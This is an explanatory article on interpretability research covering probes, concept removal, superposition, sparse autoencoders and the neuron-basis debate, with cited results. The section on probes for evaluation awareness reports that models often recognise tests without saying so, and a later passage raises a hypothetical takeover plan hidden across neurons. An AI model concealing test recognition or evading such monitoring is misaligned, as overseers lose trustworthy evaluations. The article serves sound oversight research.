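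Both probes are 100% accurate, so you can't detect the problem from their accuracy. It arises because profession happens to match gender for A and B, the people nearest the boundary. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe that maximizes the margin gives some weight to the irrelevant feature whenever this happens.

Suppose someone removes "gender" by projecting out the tilted direction. Two new people have the same profession activation, 1, and gender activations of 3 and −3. After the removal, their profession activations are −1 and 2. A classifier that had predicted profession without using gender now gives them different predictions because of their gender. Its accuracy will probably fall, and anyone using amnesic probing would conclude that it had relied on gender.

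In experiments on four datasets, including tweets and sentence pairs, repeated removal destroyed more of the useful information when the two properties were more strongly correlated, and eventually the main classifier did no better than guessing. Kumar and colleagues advise against relying on such methods where fairness is at stake, and propose a score for how much the final classifier depends on the unwanted property.

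A difference-of-means probe solves the invented example because the women average (0, 2) and the men (0, −2), so the direction between them reflects only gender. This is consistent with the better results from mean projection, but the method doesn't always work. If most of the women in the sample shared a profession, the direction would partly reflect profession too. It is safer to collect data in which the other property varies independently of the label.

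### Probes on unfamiliar text

A correlation that helps a probe on one dataset can vanish or reverse on the next. The deception probes in the previous section failed in this way, and so do probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers want reliable probes for this because models don't always mention that they have recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned this unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

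Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes on their model, which prints § when it classifies a prompt as a test. They derived four of the probes by contrasting prompts that state the situation outright, for example by telling the model that it is talking to a real user or to an evaluator. These four probes had median AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four were below chance on ordinary user chats.

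One of these four nevertheless had an AUC of 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, so it would have looked excellent if tested only there. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that difference alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The probe's AUC on the same problems was 0.427 when applied slightly later, at the start of the model's reasoning.

The same direction worked much better for steering. When the experimenters added it to the activations at several layers, the share of ordinary chats in which the model printed § rose from 14.8% to 37.5%. Pushing the other way reduced it to 0.9%. A poor detector can therefore still point along a direction that affects the model's behaviour. (Telling the model in its instructions that it was under evaluation raised the figure further, to 62.1%.)

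To detect this kind of failure, a study has to test the probe on whole datasets it has never seen and report each score separately. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test examples won't reveal the failure, because both sets share the same quirks. Donnelly and colleagues' best probe did well on ordinary chats and better on BBH, with an AUC of 0.850, but it barely beat chance on the other two datasets, so an average would have been misleading.

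### Controls in a careful study

Control tasks can test for shortcuts other than memorizing words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

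Which controls a study needs depends on what it claims:

| Claim | Controls to report |
|---|---|
| Training put the property into the activations | The same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the input vectors (sparse autoencoders need a similar baseline) |
| The probe reads the property and not a shortcut | Selectivity against random labels tied to the likely shortcut, such as word, position or prompt template |
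| The property is easy to read | Code length, or accuracy for several probe sizes and amounts of training data |
| The probe will work elsewhere | A separate score for each dataset from a source that the probe wasn't trained on |
| The model uses the property | The effect of removing it, compared with removing as many random directions, and a check that restoring the true labels repairs the damage |

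## What does a sparse autoencoder measure?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require choosing a property in advance. Researchers developed the method because the simpler approach of studying neurons one at a time had problems.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run many inputs through the network, collect the ones that activate the neuron most strongly and write down what they have in common. This works when the neuron responds to one thing, as some do. InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, has neurons that respond to curves. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of another neuron in the same network, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several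 apparently unrelated things.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the best-known explanation. It suggests that a network represents more features (variables such as whether a text is in French) than it has neurons. Because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, the network represents each feature as a direction across many neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, means that any one neuron contributes to many features.

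The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a single activation to store them in. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.6, it correctly recovers 0 and 0.6. But if both are active, at 0.8 and 0.6, then h is 0.2 and the network recovers 0.2 and 0, which are both wrong. If each feature is active on one input in twenty, independently of the other, this error occurs on only one input in four hundred, whereas a network that stored x₁ alone would be wrong about x₂ on one input in twenty.

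Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this type, with many features x and fewer activations h:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. In one experiment there were 20 features and five activations, and each feature mattered 0.7 times as much to the loss as the one before it. Without the ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were active most of the time. As the features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones, at first as pairs in opposite directions, like x₁ and x₂ above. The negative offsets in b help by cutting off the small false signals that overlapping directions produce.

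These networks demonstrate that superposition can happen. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much carries over to real networks.

Superposition doesn't require neurons. An activation counts as a neuron in their sense when the network applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately, which gives the individual activations a special status. The network applies no such function to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. One could rotate all of the stream's activations and undo the rotation in the weights that read them without changing what the model computes. Superposition there means that the stream represents more features than it has dimensions.

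As *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* explains, some researchers design networks that discourage superposition, while others try to extract the features from an ordinary network. SAEs are the main tool for extracting them.

### Encoder, latents and decoder

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. For a list of activations h from the frozen model, it works in two steps:

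1. The encoder computes a strength for every latent: f = g(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc). The function g sets most of the strengths to zero.
2. The decoder adds up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its strength: ĥ = b_pre + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

The number of latents, M, is usually several times the number of activations, and often far more. The list b_pre is a starting point that all inputs share. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions over millions or billions of stored activations to minimize

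loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Each direction must have length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The penalty affects which directions the SAE learns. For example, a layer might have two activations and a feature that lies along (0.6, 0.8). When the feature's strength is 3, the activations are (1.8, 2.4). A dictionary with one latent per neuron can rebuild these perfectly using strengths of 1.8 and 2.4, for a penalty of 4.2λ. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with one latent at strength 3, for a penalty of 3λ. So if that feature often occurs by itself, training favours the latent that matches it.

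The loss rewards a dictionary for rebuilding these particular activations from few parts, whether or not its latents mean anything to a human reader or affect the model's behavior. If the premise of superposition holds, and features are rare and lie along straight directions, the dictionary with the lowest loss should resemble the model's own features, but the SAE will return a dictionary even if the premise is false.

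The choice of data matters for the same reason. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an SAE for the chat version of an 8-billion-parameter language model. Of the datasets the team tried, a collection of a million chatbot conversations gave the most useful latents for chat applications.

### Rules for keeping latents inactive

The early SAEs used ReLU for g and relied on the penalty to keep most latents at zero. The penalty also shrinks the latents that are active. If a feature's true strength is a, and one latent matches its direction exactly, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature's strength by λ/2, even though it has found the right direction.

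Later designs control the number of active latents more directly. Suppose an SAE has four latents whose values before applying g are 2.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on one token and 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3 on another.

| Rule | Active on the first token | Active on the second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 |
| TopK with K = 2 | 2.0, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.4 |
| BatchTopK with K = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7 |
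| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7 |

TopK keeps the K largest values for each token, so it needs no penalty and doesn't shrink the values it keeps. But it uses as many latents for a comma as for a dense technical term. BatchTopK pools the values from a whole batch of tokens and keeps the largest, so the number kept can vary by token but averages K. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves any value above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths.

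Researchers describe a finished SAE with two numbers, the average count of active latents per token and the explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (sum of ‖h − average h‖²)

Allowing more active latents raises the explained variance, so either number is hard to interpret without the other. The unexplained variance may also contain something small that the model depends on. A further check is to replace h with ĥ inside the model, run the remaining layers and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

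### From a latent to a label

Each latent in a trained SAE has an index number, such as 2,713, and a direction. To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and collects the passages where that latent is most active. If they're all about bridges, "bridges" is a reasonable first guess.

Nobody can do this by hand for a million latents, so language models do most of it. One model reads the passages, with the latent's strength marked on each token, and proposes a label. A second model gets only the label and new text. In a detection test, it has to pick out the passages that activate the latent. In a simulation test, it predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

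The passages used to test a label need to include some that activate the latent weakly as well as some that activate it strongly. A latent might respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in its twenty strongest examples and to tourism in general in the thousands of weaker ones. The choice of comparison passages also affects the score, because text about bridges is easy to tell from random text but much harder to tell from text about tunnels. The score needs a baseline too, since an SAE fitted to a network with random weights can produce latents that score well.

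A good label describes what activates a latent, but not whether the latent affects the model's output. Ablation and steering test for that effect. Ablating latent i replaces h with h − fᵢdᵢ. This removes only the latent's own contribution, whereas the ablation described earlier removes everything along a direction, including contributions from overlapping features. Steering usually clamps the latent to a chosen strength c, replacing h with h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ. Both edits are made to the original activations rather than the SAE's reconstruction, so they don't add the SAE's own errors to the model.

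### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Two teams applied SAEs to language models in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small models. They found that automated labels fitted the latents better than they fitted neurons or the directions from older statistical methods. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on a single-layer model with 512 neurons. They found latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew that they couldn't have found by looking at individual neurons.

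*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to an image model. In the early layers of InceptionV1, they split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They fitted three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, to the activations of one middle layer. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the team clamped this latent to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

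About 65% of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active on a large sample of text. Even this dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them, so a missing latent is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced TopK to this work a month later, partly to reduce the number of dead latents, and fitted an SAE with 16 million latents to GPT-4. When they put the SAE's reconstructions back into GPT-4, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. That August, Google DeepMind made SAEs widely available by releasing Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third.

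Confidence in the method peaked around then. By 2025, researchers had found that many latents that seemed specific were vaguer than their labels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions a latent labelled "God" that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Some researchers began to ask whether neurons had been as hard to interpret as people thought.

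### Neurons as a rival dictionary

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE latents on a grammatical task. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They wanted to find the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that accounts for the choice.

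They estimated how much each unit contributed, kept the units with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average values. Let m be the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

If the preference for the right verb is 4 points in the full model, 3.8 in the circuit alone and 0 when every unit is set to its average, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. In the reverse test, only the circuit's units were set to their averages, to check that the preference disappeared.

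The result depended on which numbers researchers counted as neurons. A transformer's multi-layer perceptron expands its input into a long list of hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function to each, and mixes them into a shorter output that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the output. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, the circuits became about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, as few as with SAE latents. The model has some 459,000 such neurons for every token.

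This is strong evidence against the assumption that neurons are too tangled to use. Using neurons also requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. However, a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable, and the sentences came from four simple templates. The team also tested questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step, from city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

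### Are most neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others misread the cat-and-car neuron, which a 2020 article he co-wrote had made famous. Cat faces and the fronts of cars share a V shape. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature, as Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports.

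Cammarata's general explanation is "recursive generalization". A neuron starts by responding to one thing and comes to respond to related things during training, and an observer who sees only the finished neuron may miss the connection. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to words starting with "pr", to strings of apparently random characters and to some Bengali. The strings were encoded web addresses, and when Cammarata decoded them and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

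Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to combine unrelated things, a change that added no neurons shouldn't have helped so much. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds.

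The evidence is more preliminary for language models. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Earlier figures were far lower. In the 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year judged about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The models, tools and criteria differ, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, as the blogger thezvi points out. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, with the same model but a different criterion. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now finds that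 about 70% have one main meaning.

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He considers the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata accepts part of this criticism, writing that the percentage depends on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single thing. For instance, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic but also weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

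Nanda also worries that, even if everyone agreed on the 90%, understanding some of what a neuron does wouldn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act together. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it's active alongside a neuron for socks. An audit that labels neurons one by one would miss that plan.

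### Tests of the claim in November 2026

A label that is too loose should predict the neuron's behaviour badly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many perceptrons. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, and another model used the descriptions to predict the neurons' behaviour.

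It predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the test fairly easy. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with the values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the ablation damage that such a replacement could undo at best. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had one role or one that mattered much more than the rest, though the team acknowledges that some are genuinely polysemantic.

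*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper). The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by those inputs. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This partly answers Nanda's objection about loose definitions, since a shared output is a more objective reason to group the inputs together. It doesn't answer his objection about combinations, since Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related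 concepts.

Tigges and colleagues also reported that neurons are sparse. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked this figure on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each model needs to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss.

| Model family (smallest to largest) | Neurons needed per token |
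|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite, 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases, but the number of neurons needed still rises because larger models have so many more. In Goodfire's own test model, the share kept rose from 7.8% to about 18% when inneratom-ai counted the perceptron that processes every token, which Goodfire had left out. Even with a good label for every neuron in Gemma 3 27B, a researcher could still face 286,000 labels for one token. An SAE gives a much shorter list, typically tens or hundreds of latents per layer, but has a larger reconstruction error.

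Neurons with one clear meaning each also wouldn't rule out superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 459,000 neurons, and each adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, which makes 112 neurons per dimension. Unless most of the neurons duplicate one another, the stream must hold far more meanings than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Cammarata could therefore be right about neurons even if the residual stream still requires an SAE or something like it.

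### Concepts with more than one dimension

SAE features and neurons each represent a concept with a single direction, but some concepts need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and a day's position on it is more informative than either coordinate alone.

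An SAE can only approximate a circle with a set of separate directions. Suppose a concept can be anywhere on a circle of radius one, and the SAE uses one latent at a time. If the nearest latent's direction is at an angle δ from the true position, the best strength is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin²δ. With 6 evenly spaced latents, δ is at most 30 degrees, so the worst-case error is 25%. It falls to 6.7% with 12 latents and 1.7% with 24. A larger SAE can therefore keep lowering its loss by dividing the same concept among more latents. A researcher who reads the latents one by one will see many narrow features and may never notice the circle. Engels and colleagues found theirs by grouping latents with similar directions and looking at each group as a whole.

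Curvature also causes problems for steering, which moves activations in a straight line. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a network that represents the position of a car on a simulated hill. Moving the activations in a straight line from one position to another took them through regions where the network's output was garbled. Some of the lines crossed the activations for a different position, and the car jumped there.

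Newer methods look for small groups of dimensions instead of single directions. In an image model, such a method represents a rabbit with a few dimensions, placing the ears in one part of that space and the face in another. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, described this work in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He expects different tools to replace the SAE in different parts of the network. He forecasts a method of this kind for the residual stream, neurons for the perceptrons, and, for attention, a separate technique that breaks up the weights.

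## When do sparse autoencoder features mislead?

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary the way they check a probe against its labels. They rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations and how well labels fit the latents. An SAE can score well on these measures even when its latents are wrong or incomplete, and sometimes even when its directions are largely random.

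### Good reconstructions without the true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations, so that they would know the true features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at once, so the SAEs had the right size and sparsity. To check whether an SAE had found a feature, they looked for the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length one, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

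In the easier version of the test, all features were active equally often. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last kind nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

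In the more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four SAEs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The loss makes this bias toward common features likely because missing a rare feature, even one a safety researcher is looking for, hardly changes the average error. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE that captures only those already reconstructs much of the data.

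The artificial features were independent, while real ones often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would be even harder. They also ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial model whose features correlate and form hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same artificial model with its recommended settings, and they scored between 0.56 and 0.79 on a similar measure. Some of the failure may therefore come from the training settings rather than the designs.

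### High scores from random directions

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when part of it can't learn. They trained three handicapped versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
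- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate each latent, and only the thresholds and directions can adapt.

They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on four tests: explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Interpretability was scored with the detection test for latents' labels. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other examples and fits a probe to that latent alone, or to the best five. Causal editing changes latents to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without affecting other facts about Paris. Its score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

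The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

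The paper's headline figures use the best handicapped version on each test, which scores 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single handicapped version matches the trained SAE on all three tests, but the scores are still surprisingly high. In sparse probing, where guessing gets 0.50, even latents that respond to random combinations of activations reach 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

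Calling the soft-frozen version "random" slightly overstates its randomness, because training can still adjust its directions and its encoder is free to learn. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value, so the component at right angles to that value, which training can determine, can make up to 36% of the direction's squared length. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces this share to less than 10%. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but sparse probing only fell to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68, so most of the result doesn't depend on training's ability to adjust the directions.

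On Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE scored 0.77 in sparse probing and 0.53 in causal editing, while the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.75 and 0.52. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 in causal editing, because it would preserve every other fact but fail to change the target, so we can learn little about either dictionary from these editing scores.

The fully trained SAEs scored significantly better across both models and several versions, in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The findings make a high score on these tests weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, but they don't show that the latents are meaningless.

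### Interpretable latents in a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They took models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They fitted ordinary TopK SAEs to the results and had another language model label a sample of the latents. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. (In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower.)

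In a control experiment, the team gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the label scores fell to roughly chance. The labels therefore depend on each token having a consistent input. This suggests that the latents arise because a random network turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can dedicate a latent to it.

The mathematics is simple for a single matrix multiplication. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most of the strengths in z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

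Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W changes the feature directions but not their strengths, z. An SAE fitted to Wx can therefore find sparse structure that was already in the text, even though W is untrained. In small simulations, random networks with nonlinear layers also produced activations that SAEs could describe sparsely.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many distinct tokens each latent responds to. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they mostly respond to one or a few. A latent for sarcasm would therefore be better evidence of something the model learned than a latent for the word "bridge", but an average label score counts both equally. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than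 in a random one, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks.

### A different dictionary for every seed

An SAE starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If there were one correct dictionary and SAEs reliably found it, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

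Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. Smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to words such as "the" in legal language, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.91, but the most similar latent in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.27.

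Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which did best on artificial data, were less consistent on real data than SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. On average, latents reappeared 75% of the time. This is higher than in the earlier work, but they compared only decoder directions and used a different model. Most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never.

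Switching off a given number of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four compensates for how rarely unstable latents are active. The unstable latents were also more often about spelling. Their labels mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. Two SAEs may divide this region along different directions, just as two pairs of perpendicular axes can describe the same sheet of paper without sharing an axis. However, the region is large, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the layer's, so it is easier to find again in another run than a particular latent is.

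### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and a larger SAE can contain features that a smaller one misses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction had added something new, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated what was there. By a similarity cut-off based on this test, 657 of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE were new compared with the SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

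The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. But larger ones can merge simple concepts into combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it can describe the same square with a single latent. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations even if the model keeps colour and shape separate.

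Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE rebuilt 49,152 latents from 2,304 parts, using about four parts per latent. A latent for Albert Einstein was split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

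The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so GPT-2 could well have a feature for Einstein in addition to features for scientists and Germany. Still, the experiment shows that a latent with a clear label may not be a basic unit of the model. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

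Splitting occurs when one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for words starting with "L" and words starting with "l". They detect splits by checking whether adding a second latent makes a sparse probe much better at recognising the letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) applies the same test and counts a split when the F1 score rises by more than 0.03. Splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher can find both latents and use them together.

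Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with S, along direction s, and another for the word "short", along direction t. The two directions are at right angles and have length one. The word "short" also starts with S, so its activations contain s + t. Two dictionaries can rebuild this perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active latents for "snake" | Active latents for "short" | Sparsity penalty for "short" |
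|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | s at strength 1 | s and t, both at strength 1 | 2λ |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | s at strength 1 | (s + t)/√2 at strength 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has a lower loss, so training favours it. Its first latent responds to "snake", "sun" and "silver" and looks like a perfect detector for words that start with S, but it's inactive for "short" because the latent for "short" also encodes that the word starts with S.

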